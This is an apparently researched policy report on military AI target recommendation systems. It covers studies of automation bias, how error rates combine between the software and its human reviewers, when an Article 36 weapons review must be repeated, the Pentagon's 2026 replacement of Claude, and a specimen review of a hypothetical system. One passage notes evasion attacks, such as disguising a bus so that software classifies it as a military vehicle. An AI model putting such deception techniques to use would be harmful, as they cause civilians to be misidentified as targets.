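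Participants changed their answers in 23% of the trials with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that further knowledge corrects this.

These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they do not measure how often people missed the machine's mistakes. Many participants could also barely do the task, so they had little to lose by taking advice. In five practice rounds, with clear images and no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, when guessing would have averaged 2.5.

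In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) used a simulated drone mission and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall the symbol. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which participants answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

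| | University sample, in person | Online sample |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. When a version of the robot showed its answer in a text box, participants still changed their identification in 65.1% of disagreements. Participants' initial confidence mattered more. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer had rated their initial confidence at 66% on average, compared with 49% for those who changed it.

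Participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They couldn't look at the symbol again, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. They had to weigh a faint memory against the advice of a robot that, in the online experiment, they rated as more capable than themselves. An officer who sees only a name and a score is in a similar position. But Holbrook and colleagues caution that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for studies of people with relevant expertise.

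### Officer cadets

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets did the aircraft task in May 2025. In the easier trials, participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong in these trials, the cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the survey group.

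Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but they did not test this directly. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. They were better at the task too, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft compared with 52% for the public. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, but not for nationality or the three-year gap.

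Reviewers can approve a wrong recommendation even without automation bias, because they may independently make the same error. Cadets misidentified 23% of the practice aircraft when they had no advice, and they would have agreed with the machine if it had made the same mistake.

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, found no clear effect of AI advice. In 2024 they asked 81 Australian cadets to act as gunners protecting a reconnaissance team. Each cadet watched 12 video clips and decided whether to shoot a person who might be holding a weapon, a camera or a phone. Some clips carried labels like those that image-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference, even when the researchers blurred the footage for a second group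 of 27 cadets.

The cadets seem to have trusted their own eyes, according to Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* The researchers had also told them that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some cadets to ignore the labels. But the blurred round produced only 324 decisions, about 108 for each condition (right label, wrong label or no label), so a real difference of ten percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

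The Australian cadets could watch someone raise a rifle, whereas Holbrook's participants had to rely on memory. This may explain much of the difference between the two results. If so, reviewers should be better at catching software that mistakes a bus for a tank than software that mistakes a civilian for a member of an armed group, because they can check the first mistake by looking at the image.

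### Trusting the machine too little

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good evidence that it is reliable. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes an experiment he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, especially if expected collateral damage was high. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias.

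*Black Box Warfare* (2026) seems to be the published version of this work. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a detailed replica of a real targeting system. Because the experiments were large and realistic, they are strong evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically approve whatever a machine recommends.

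But a lower approval rate makes the approved list more accurate only if reviewers reject a larger share of the wrong recommendations than of the correct ones. Suppose a system recommends 900 fighters and 100 civilians, and distrustful reviewers reject half of each group. They approve 450 fighters and 50 civilians. This halves the number of mistaken targets, but civilians are still 10% of the approved targets. The comparison with human advisers is also ambiguous, since the participants may have trusted intelligence officers too much rather than the machine too little.

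Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials, among both the cadets and the public. This figure is probably much too high, because it includes every case in which someone did not switch answers after receiving correct advice. The cadets' figure is based on 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easier trials in which they would have received any AI advice. It therefore seems to include cadets who had no reason to switch because their first answer was already right.

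People can still die when operators distrust a machine that is right. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defense units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. The system had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and its means of recognizing friendly aircraft, and partly to an established practice of relying on the automated settings.

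The Patriot crews could have intervened, since the manufacturer has described the system as having automated operations with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. But Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* argues that watching an automated process and stopping it when it goes wrong is hard to do well. It names automation bias among the crews as one of the main causes.

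The Army had also trained the crews to trust the software, according to a Pentagon task force finding reported by MIT Technology Review. The task force found that the operating procedure was "largely automatic" and said a heavy missile attack would require such a design. In Iraq, however, the United States and its allies deployed 62 Patriot batteries, which shot down only eight or nine missiles. They also shot down the two friendly aircraft, so almost one in five of the objects they destroyed was friendly. The low base rate of enemy missiles helps to explain this proportion.

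The Army psychologist John Hawley led the Army's efforts to make Patriot operators more vigilant after the accidents. His *Patriot Wars*, a 2017 report for the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes the accidents to a complex mix of human and machine failures. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot as one of four cases to show how flaws in software development and procurement contribute to military accidents. Telling crews to be more skeptical would not have fixed those flaws.

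CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* traces automation bias to the user, the technical design and the organization. The organization can matter even when individual operators have no particular bias because, as Kahn and colleagues point out, a procedure could instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The Israeli army reportedly permitted staff to adopt Lavender's lists, which would be an example.

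### Which remedies help?

Warning people that a machine makes mistakes has had inconsistent results. Holbrook's robot introduced itself as fallible, and most participants still deferred to it when it disagreed with them. The Australian cadets received a similar warning and apparently ignored even the correct labels. A warning does not help a reviewer tell good recommendations from bad ones.

General information about reliability has the same weakness. Kahn and colleagues told cadets and members of the public either that their adviser had been extensively tested and trained or that this work was still under way. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials with the supposedly well-tested adviser, compared with 4.6% with the other. The public barely distinguished between the two. The researchers had randomized the accuracy of the advice, so the supposedly well-tested adviser was no more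 accurate. Kahn and colleagues nonetheless take the cadets' response as a sign that their trust was better calibrated. In a real headquarters, a supplier's unsupported claim of extensive testing might likewise make officers less likely to question the software.

Another remedy is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation first, or showing the AI's advice only on request, and cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced excessive trust in AI. Yet their own participants had committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most changed it when the robot disagreed. Deciding first may help an analyst who has good evidence to consider, but it did little for people who were unsure what they had seen.

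Explanations made participants in the Israeli experiments more willing to accept a machine's advice but also, according to the abstract, led them to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. Citing a 2025 review, Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The review found that the most effective designs encourage users to verify the machine's output independently. A list of suspicious phone calls, for example, would explain a recommendation, but the user would still need to verify who had used the phone.

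The evidence on training comes mainly from comparing people who already differed. Horowitz and Kahn's most AI-literate participants switched less often, as did the West Point cadets, but neither study randomly assigned training. A more convincing experiment would train a random half of a group of analysts, then give everyone the same mix of right and wrong recommendations.

### From volunteers to trained analysts

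Experiments with students and online volunteers can show that people sometimes defer to bad advice, and which conditions make this more likely. Horowitz and Kahn's participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice when the task was harder. But a reviewer cannot learn from such experiments what percentage of errors an intelligence unit will catch.

Trained analysts have some clear advantages. They may know the region and the armed group, have access to other sources, and expect to answer for their mistakes. But they may also have worked for twelve hours under pressure to produce more targets. One officer reported spending 20 seconds on each Lavender recommendation. If that was typical, many analysts never used their expertise. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of such hasty decisions were probably wrong.

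The aircraft experiments also gave wrong advice about half the time, whereas a system in service might be wrong one time in ten. Rare errors may be harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. This fits the testimony that Israeli staff stopped making fuller checks once they found that Lavender was usually right. Experiments in which half the advice is wrong may therefore underestimate how much experienced users come to rely on an accurate system.

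Few of these studies lasted long enough for such habits to form. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then had to choose whether to sacrifice soldiers or civilians. After the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of these 30 changed again. The dilemma had no factually correct answer, so the cadets had no machine error to catch. But the results suggest that a familiar machine can be about as persuasive as a familiar person, and that some people change their minds easily even when lives are at stake.

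### Calculating the team error rate

The team error rate, or the share of approved targets that are wrong, depends on three quantities. If *e* is the share of the software's recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *r* the share of correct recommendations that they mistakenly reject, then:

team error rate = *e* × (1 − *c*) ÷ [*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × (1 − *r*)]

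Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers reject 5% of the correct ones. They approve 855 correct targets. The number of wrong targets they approve depends on how many errors they catch:

| Errors caught | Wrong targets approved | All targets approved | Team error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 875 | 2.3% |
| 50% | 50 | 905 | 5.5% |
| 20% | 80 | 935 | 8.6% |
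| 5% | 95 | 950 | 10.0% |

The software is the same in every row, so testing it alone would give a 10% error rate each time. With good reviewers, about one in 44 approved targets is wrong, and with poor ones, about one in 12. Reviewers who catch only 5% of the errors are no better than chance, because they also reject 5% of the correct recommendations. To bring the team error rate below 1%, the reviewers would have to catch at least 92 of the 100 errors.

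The share of errors that analysts catch in one test may not hold for other analysts, or for the same analysts under greater pressure. It can also fall sharply when the software and the reviewer rely on the same faulty information, such as an outdated phone record.

Better software can even lead the team to approve more wrong targets. Suppose engineers halve the system's error rate, so that only 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The checkers notice the improvement and become less careful, and the share of errors they catch falls from 80% to 20%. They now approve 40 wrong targets instead of 20, and the team error rate rises from 2.3% to about 4.2%. A weapons reviewer who tested only the software would conclude that it had become twice as safe. The reviewer would have to test the software together with the people who use it to discover that the number of wrong targets approved had doubled.

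## Does an approval still hold when the software changes?

A reviewer approves a system as it was when tested, but an armed force can later modify it in ways that change how often it is wrong, even if its name stays the same. Lawyers agree that some changes require a new review, but disagree about how large a change has to be and whether reviewers should keep checking a system that nobody has deliberately altered.

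A product can change a great deal while keeping the same name. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, Croxton (2026) reported that the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems the military used to analyze data.

### What can change after approval

Each row of the table is a separate, invented example.

| What changes | Example | Effect on errors |
|---|---|---|
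| Model | A new version is wrong about 2% of the vehicles and 18% of the buildings it recommends, instead of 10% of each | If it recommends equal numbers of both, precision stays at 90%, but errors about buildings almost double |
| Training data | Engineers retrain the software to recognize disguised tanks | It finds more tanks but may also list trucks that resemble them |
| Threshold | Staff move from the strict to the middle threshold in the invented city | Precision falls from 95% to 74% |
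| Category of person | A list of 1,000 suspected commanders, 5% of them wrong, grows by 19,000 suspected junior members, 15% of them wrong | The number of wrong names rises from 50 to 2,900 |
| Place | The force moves from a city with 30,000 fighters to one of the same size with 3,000 | Precision falls from 74% to 21% |
| Operators' procedure | Operators catch 20% of the system's errors instead of 80% | The team error rate rises from 2.3% to 8.6% |

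Only the first two changes in the table require new software. Staff can move the threshold in the settings, and a commander can change the category, the place or the procedure with an order. If a state required a new review for every software version and nothing else, its lawyers would examine trivial updates, such as a correction to the map display, and miss the last four changes.

The tank example is based on a May 2025 symposium scenario that US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough describe in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. In that scenario, the enemy puts tires on its tanks, the attacking force's sensors stop recognizing them, and the force updates its software. Such an update could make the software better at finding tanks but worse at excluding trucks loaded with tires. A test that counted only the tanks the software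 found would show an improvement.

### When is a system "new"?

In Buchan's view, an existing weapon, means or method of warfare becomes "new" under Article 36 after a material change. For example, if engineers modified the software that defends a state's computer networks so that it could pursue attackers into their own networks, the state would have to review it again. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not require a new review. Buchan would also require one when the state's legal obligations change, even if the system stays the same.

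The British rule is broader. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016), "any change" in a system's use or capability leads to a further review. Buchan cites this passage in support of the material-change test, but the passage does not require the change to be material. The British review list includes software for processing target data, so it would cover a target recommendation system. British lawyers record their decisions not to review something. If they decided not to review a mapping program and a unit later added a targeting function, the record would show that they had considered it only as a map. British practice may have changed since 2016.

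Other tests depend on a weapon's function or effects. A Belgian officer writes on the ICRC's blog that a weapon already in the arsenal is reviewed again if a modification, such as a new accessory, alters its function. According to McKee and Colclough, under US Army rules, soldiers' modifications to a weapon invalidate the original legal opinion if they substantially change its intended use or anticipated effects.

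These tests can lead to different answers when staff lower a threshold. The system still lists suspected fighters, so a lawyer could say its function is the same. But its effects are very different if the share of civilians on the list rises from 5% to 26%. Buchan's test could support either answer, because he excludes the lighter drone on the grounds that its functionality has not materially changed. It would make more sense to treat a change as material if it could have led the reviewer to reject the system or attach different conditions. A large fall in precision would then count even if nobody had changed the code.

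### Should reviews continue after deployment?

Australia's 2024 guide, which Buchan quotes, extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including "in-service use". Colonel Damian Copeland of the Australian Defence Force describes three stages of review in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024). Lawyers first inform the designers about the law, then decide before anyone uses the weapon whether it is lawful, and finally monitor its legality during armed conflict. Buchan cites an article by Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders that supports continuous review, but rejects the idea because Article 36 covers only what is new.

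The article's wording supports Buchan, since adoption is the last stage it mentions. But somebody has to keep measuring a system's performance to know whether it has materially changed. Buchan acknowledges that some AI systems go on learning in use and may behave in ways that tests did not reveal. Such systems may change without an update for a lawyer to review. Even a program that never changes can become less accurate as people's behavior changes. A state could therefore apply Buchan's test by monitoring the system continuously and starting a new legal review only when the measurements change enough. Australia's third stage may be much the same in practice.

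Copeland's argument concerns autonomous weapons, which perform some of the distinction, proportionality and precautions tasks that traditional reviews mostly leave to commanders. Copeland therefore wants reviewers to test whether a weapon can perform those tasks lawfully in different terrain, weather and tactical situations. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, likewise regard reviews as a way to restrict these weapons where they cannot comply with the law predictably and reliably.

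When software only recommends targets, a human still makes the legal judgment, so the case for adopting the whole Australian procedure is weaker. But the case for monitoring is almost as strong, because an officer who rejects a bad recommendation prevents one mistake but cannot tell from that recommendation alone whether the system has become less reliable since last month.

In *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Netta Goussac and Liivoja extend Copeland's approach to military AI in general. They recommend examining whether international law regulates what a system does, and warn that an overly legalistic debate about whether the system is "new" could make reviews less useful.

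### Lessons from cyber tools

Military lawyers already have some experience with software that changes quickly. Vestner and Borgesano explain that armed forces generally design a cyber tool for a particular operation or target and may have to modify it often, so lawyers may need to review it repeatedly, even during hostilities. For AI, they suggest borrowing a standard from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations. That standard requires a new review after "significant changes" but not after minor ones that leave the operational effects the same. Lowering a threshold could be a significant change by this standard, because changing that one number can add thousands of people to a list.

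Vestner and Borgesano also recommend considering the German model, in which lawyers review cyber tools alongside operational planning and combine the review with precautions in attack. A lawyer working beside the planners could learn about a new threshold the day they introduced it, while a ministry committee might not hear for months. But that lawyer might have no statistician to consult. Operators may quickly notice that a cyber tool has failed to disable a network, but a rise in a target recommendation system's false positives can go unnoticed until somebody checks a sample of its recommendations.

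### Lavender and junior members

According to +972's sources, the Israeli army in earlier wars attacked individuals at home only if they were senior, but Lavender also marked junior members. It is not publicly known whether Lavender once searched only for commanders, so the reports are clearer evidence of a change in the army's practice than of a change in the software.

Israel is not a party to the Protocol, but the case is a good test of the rival definitions. If a reviewer had approved Lavender only for finding commanders, the British rule would require a new review because the use had changed. Buchan's test should lead to the same result. Buchan warns that Where's Daddy? creates a clear risk of excessive civilian harm because it can track low-level targets to their homes. A condition strict enough for strikes on a few dozen commanders might be far too weak for strikes on thousands of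 junior members.

The original evidence of accuracy would no longer match the people on the list. In the table's example, 19 of every 20 people on the longer list belong to a group that the original tests did not cover. A defender of the original approval could reply that the software still did the same job, and that commanders assess proportionality separately for each strike. This would be a reasonable argument under a strict function test, but it would not show that the software is accurate for the untested group.

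If the army had never used Lavender to choose targets before October 2023, there was no earlier approval to extend. A state bound by Article 36 would then have had to review the system as a new means of warfare, or its use as a new method.

### From Claude to Grok and ChatGPT

In 2026 the Pentagon replaced one company's language model with others while continuing to use Maven. The main events were:

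- **February:** Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model available in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026).
- **March:** The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported a six-month deadline for removing Claude from classified networks. On March 20 a Marine Corps colonel said the Corps would not use Claude in Maven, according to Janes' *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (2026).
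- **June:** The Pentagon's AI chief declared under oath that xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven's work during the war against Iran, as Just Security reports.
- **September:** Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said all Maven work had moved away from Claude "months ago", according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Later that month a court upheld the Pentagon's decision (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) covers the ruling).

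Claude also reportedly contributed to the Iran campaign. A BBC article that Prensa Libre republished as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) describes Claude as analyzing intelligence data in Maven, but public accounts do not establish which tasks Claude and Grok each performed or on which days. Michael said that Maven users had also tried newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT, but this does not show that ChatGPT helped select targets in Iran.

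According to Michael, users liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok "way faster" than both. He also said the models had different strengths depending on the mission. If he is right, replacing Claude changed Maven's capability, and the British rule would call for a further review.

Buchan's test is harder to apply because the switch did not change Maven's overall purpose. Yet two language models can summarize the same intelligence reports differently, and one may omit a crucial fact. A reviewer would need to compare the models' errors on the same reports to decide whether the change was material. Michael's remarks concerned speed and users' preferences, and Vincent does not report a legal review of the switch. Lawyers may have conducted one in secret, though US policy may not have required it if the Pentagon does not consider Maven a weapon system.

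The Pentagon switched from Claude because of a dispute over Anthropic's contractual limits on how the military could use it, not because Claude had become less accurate. If a reviewer had relied on those limits as a safeguard, the approval would need another look even if the replacement made fewer mistakes.

Scientific American reported that replacing a model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Analysts who had learned to recognize Claude's typical mistakes might miss the different mistakes Grok makes.

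### The cost of frequent reviews

Michael said that the leading model changes every month, perhaps every week, and that the Pentagon wants to use several. If three suppliers each released a monthly update, there would be 36 new versions to review each year, far more than the two or three reviews Sweden's delegation completed. SIPRI's *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews* warned in 2015 that testing weapons with automated features takes considerable money and technical resources, and recommended that states cooperate to reduce the cost.

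Many review procedures are also designed for the purchase of a finished product. Goussac and Liivoja observe that buying some AI systems is more like buying a service, because the supplier keeps changing them. A review at the time of purchase may therefore provide little information about the version in use a year later.

Delaying an update for legal review can endanger soldiers and civilians. In the scenario with the tires, the force might need an update within hours. An update that stopped the software from mistaking buses for tanks would also have to wait. McKee and Colclough, in their Lieber Institute article, call the US Army's centralized process a single point of failure. They suggest letting lawyers in the field do preliminary reviews, or having headquarters review a basic system and lawyers in the theater of war review modifications.

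The second arrangement would suit target recommendation systems better, because headquarters could approve a range of thresholds, places and categories in advance. Lawyers in the theater could then act quickly on small changes but would have to send larger ones back to headquarters. McKee and Colclough also suggest defining a substantial modification more strictly. That could save time, but a definition based on how much code had changed would exempt some of the most dangerous changes.

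### Triggers agreed in advance

A state could decide during the first review which events would require another. Article 36 (2016), an advocacy group named after the rule, worked with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic to draw lessons from other fields of regulation. Their proposals include automatic ongoing review and another review when new evidence of harm appears. Evidence of harm is an important trigger, but it may come only after a strike has killed civilians.

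A fall in measured precision could give an earlier warning. Suppose a reviewer approves a system with a precision of 90%, and the military must request a new review if fewer than 85% of recommendations in a random sample are correct. The table shows how often samples of two sizes would trigger a review, assuming that the checkers make no mistakes and the system's errors are independent.

| True precision | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 |
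|---|---|---|
| Still 90% | About 4% of the time | Less than 1% |
| Fallen to 80% | About 87% | About 98% |

The larger sample causes fewer unnecessary reviews and misses fewer serious declines. Neither sample would reliably detect a small decline, and an average could hide a large decline in a single district or group. The method also fails if the military broadens its definition of a fighter.

A change of category, a new model supplier, a threshold or place outside the approved range, or a reduction in human checking should therefore trigger a review regardless of the measurements. Routine updates from the same supplier might need only a quick comparison with the approved version, followed by a full review if the errors had increased or shifted to different people or objects.

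Congress has considered legislation that would partly do this. Just Security reports that the Senate's 2026 defense bill would require an updated legal review for military AI used in targeting, in addition to a review of its design and another before it is fielded. The House version would extend the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force.

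The rules would also have to cover what happens during a new review. Staff could usually return to the last approved threshold or software version and keep working. If the government had barred that version's supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, they would not have this option, so a reviewer would need to examine the replacement before staff lost the old model.

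## What would an adequate review have to test?

A reviewer can approve a target recommendation system, refuse it, or approve it with conditions. Conditional approval will often suit these systems best, because their error rates vary so much between places and uses. But a reviewer can write useful conditions only if tests have shown where the software and its users make mistakes.

### Approval, refusal and conditions

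Article 36 allows conditional approval because it covers weapons whose use would be unlawful in "some" circumstances as well as in all. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous weapon that sets its targets on fire. No general rule bans incendiary weapons, but using them against people can breach the rule against unnecessary suffering. A reviewer should therefore allow the weapon only against structures and empty vehicles. The armed force then writes this condition into its operating procedures or its rules of engagement, the orders on when units may use force.

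Buchan calls the review a "dyadic process", in which the reviewer explains to commanders how they can use a system lawfully. The reviewer knows how the system performs in general, while the commander knows the circumstances of a particular attack. In Buchan's view, the reviewer of Where's Daddy? must warn commanders that tracking people to their homes risks excessive civilian harm. The reviewer must also require a careful collateral damage estimate before each attack, and remind commanders to consider attacking at a later hour or using a smaller weapon.

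This advice is sound, but commanders already have most of these duties under the rules on proportionality and precautions. A commander would learn more from a warning that the system gives the wrong address one time in 12, and that most of these errors involve apartment blocks.

Buchan also puts the burden of proof on the technical experts, who must satisfy the reviewer that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may have to restrict the system to defense or to stable environments, or require direct human control at all times. If those measures are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may refuse approval. With a target recommendation system, a human already approves every target, so requiring human control would add little. The reviewer needs to specify what that human must do.

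### A specimen review

Suppose an army wants to use a hypothetical system called Tern against an armed group that holds a city. Tern recommends as targets both military vehicles that it detects in drone video and people whose phone records suggest that they belong to the group.

The reviewer first records the intended use: the categories of target, the places, the expected number of recommendations a day, and the people who will check them. A vague purpose such as "supporting targeting" would leave nothing definite to test. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a bill by U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would require similar documentation, including known limitations and failure modes.

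The test footage should contain about as many civilian vehicles for each military one as the real city does, because precision falls when targets are rare. It should also be new to the software. Testers can establish the truth by placing some of the vehicles themselves. The results might look like this:

| Setting | Recommendations checked | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open country by day | 600 | 582 | 97% |
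| City by day | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| City at night | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| All settings | 1,000 | 916 | 92% |

The overall figure of 92% is high mainly because most of the recommendations came from open country. If a third had come from each setting, the figure would have been about 84%. The reviewer could approve Tern for vehicles by day but refuse it for the city at night, where more than a third of its recommendations were wrong.

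The phone records are harder to test. The army could ask a panel of analysts to judge 300 of the people Tern recommended, using only evidence that Tern did not have, such as captured membership lists. Suppose the panel judges 210 to be fighters and 30 to be civilians, and cannot decide about the other 60. Tern's precision is then between 70% and 90%. The reviewer should plan for the lower figure, even though the supplier might prefer to leave out the undecided cases and report 88%. The panel may have been undecided about those people because there was little evidence against them.

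The reviewer would also want separate results for groups that the software might often misclassify as fighters, such as police officers and fighters' relatives. If the samples were too small for separate results, the reviewer could bar Tern from recommending people as targets but let analysts use its scores to decide whom to investigate.

Even that use raises a legal question unrelated to accuracy, because Tern would process the phone records of a whole city. Buchan argues that reviewers must consider every rule of international law that binds the state, including the right to privacy, although lawyers disagree about how far that right applies in war or abroad. A reviewer could tell commanders to consider limiting the scope, duration and intensity of the surveillance. Such limits may conflict with efforts to improve accuracy, since the engineers will probably want more data.

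### Ambulances, aid convoys and water jugs

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark people and objects that the Geneva Conventions protect, and intentionally attacking them is a war crime. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* reports that the Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognize humanitarian workers. The article proposes a pass/fail test that software would fail if it recommended a strike when a protected emblem was present. Before deployment, senior commanders would also have to confirm that testers had validated the system for local aid organizations and civilian conditions.

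This would be one of the easier tests to run, because testers know which vehicles they have marked. But passing a small test means little. If Tern recommended none of 30 marked ambulances, its true error rate for ambulances could still be about 10%. If it recommended none of 300, the rate is unlikely to be above 1%. Some of the emblems should be dirty, partly hidden or visible only from an angle, as they often would be in a war.

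Recognizing emblems would prevent only some mistakes. The article begins with four attacks but mentions visible markings in only one, the Israeli strike on a World Central Kitchen convoy in April 2024. World Central Kitchen has its own logo, so a test limited to the three protected emblems would not have covered it. In Kabul in August 2021 and southern Lebanon in November 2023, strikes killed civilians after people loaded water jugs into cars. The article suggests that software trained to look for car bombs may have recommended those cars, but says nobody outside the militaries knows how they chose the targets.

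Tern's reviewer should therefore include innocent activities that resemble military ones. Aid workers often travel in convoys, drive armored vehicles and talk regularly to armed groups, and families load heavy containers into cars when they flee. The test should also include deliberate deception. Buchan describes "evasion attacks", in which someone changes the appearance of a school bus so that software classifies it as a military transport.

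An enemy could also misuse an emblem by painting a red cross on an ammunition truck. The pass/fail test would stop the software from recommending the truck, but this drawback is modest because officers with other evidence of misuse could still investigate it.

### Testing Tern with its users

The reviewer next needs the team error rate. To measure it, testers could have the army's own analysts work ordinary shifts at the pace the army expects in war, reviewing recommendations that include known mistakes. The table uses Tern's results for vehicles in the city by day, when 10% of its recommendations are wrong, and assumes analysts reject 5% of the correct ones.

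| Recommendations per eight-hour shift | Time for each | Errors caught | Team error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 minutes | 80% | 2.3% |
| 160 | 3 minutes | 50% | 5.5% |
| 480 | 1 minute | 20% | 8.6% |

Ten analysts working five shifts each at the slowest pace would see about 200 of the system's mistakes, enough to estimate the share they catch to within about six percentage points. Mistakes should be no more common in the test than in real use, because people may become less careful when a system is usually right.

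If the government had set a ceiling of 3% for this category of target, only the slowest pace would pass. The reviewer could then limit each analyst to 40 recommendations a shift. Small Wars Journal (2026), citing The Economist, reports that American engineers expect targeting systems to go from 400 to 5,000 targets soon, a rate "beyond human scope". If those are daily figures and each target needs one check, the limit would require 10 analysts for 400 targets and 125 for 5,000. A large military could probably find 125 analysts, but it would have to train them before the war.

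### The conditions for approval

The reviewer might approve Tern on these conditions:

1. Tern may recommend military vehicles by day. Its phone scores may only suggest people to investigate.
2. The threshold stays at the setting the testers used.
3. Each analyst checks no more than 40 recommendations a shift.
4. Before approving a target, the analyst finds supporting evidence that Tern did not use, checks the date of the latest image, and looks for signs of civilians.
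5. Tern logs its version, its score, the evidence behind each recommendation, and the analyst's decision and reasons.
6. A new place, category, threshold or software supplier requires a new review, as does a fall in precision below an agreed level.

The fourth condition matters more than a minimum review time, because an analyst can spend 12 minutes looking at the same misleading video, or at outdated images like those of the school in Minab.

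The reviewer could use the log to see whether analysts follow the procedure. If an analyst approved 300 targets in a shift and gave the same reason for each, the reviewer could tell that the check had become a formality. Investigators could also use the log after a strike to establish whether any error came from the software, the analyst or an old file.

### Which parts does Article 36 require?

Article 36 prescribes no method of review. Buchan stresses that it requires a legal assessment, and does not require a study of the weapon's efficiency, ethics or cost. The number of enemy tanks Tern misses is therefore mostly the army's own concern, whereas the number of buses it mistakes for tanks bears directly on distinction. On a reasonable reading, the specimen review divides as follows:

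| Part of the review | What Article 36 arguably requires | What is a matter of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | A description of the expected use | The level of detail |
| Precision | Enough evidence to judge whether the expected use is lawful | Sample sizes and separate figures for each group |
| Emblems | Attention to foreseeable attacks on protected people | A pass/fail standard |
| Team error rate | Attention to how people will use the system | The 3% ceiling |
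| Threshold and checks | Any condition without which the use would be unlawful | Stricter limits |
| Logging | Probably nothing specific | The whole requirement |
| New reviews | A review after a material change | Regular sampling and numerical triggers |

The argument for the middle column is that a state cannot "determine" whether using Tern would be unlawful without some idea of how often Tern leads people to attack civilians. A government could reply that the reviewer does not need the software's error rate because officers verify every target. This would be reasonable if the government had evidence that the officers catch most mistakes, but it would have to test the team to get that evidence.

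### Proposals in Congress

In 2026 members of the US Congress proposed rules that would require some of these tests. The most important proposals are in the two versions of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. None appears to have become law by early December.

| Proposal | Would it cover recommendation software? | Most relevant requirement |
|---|---|---|
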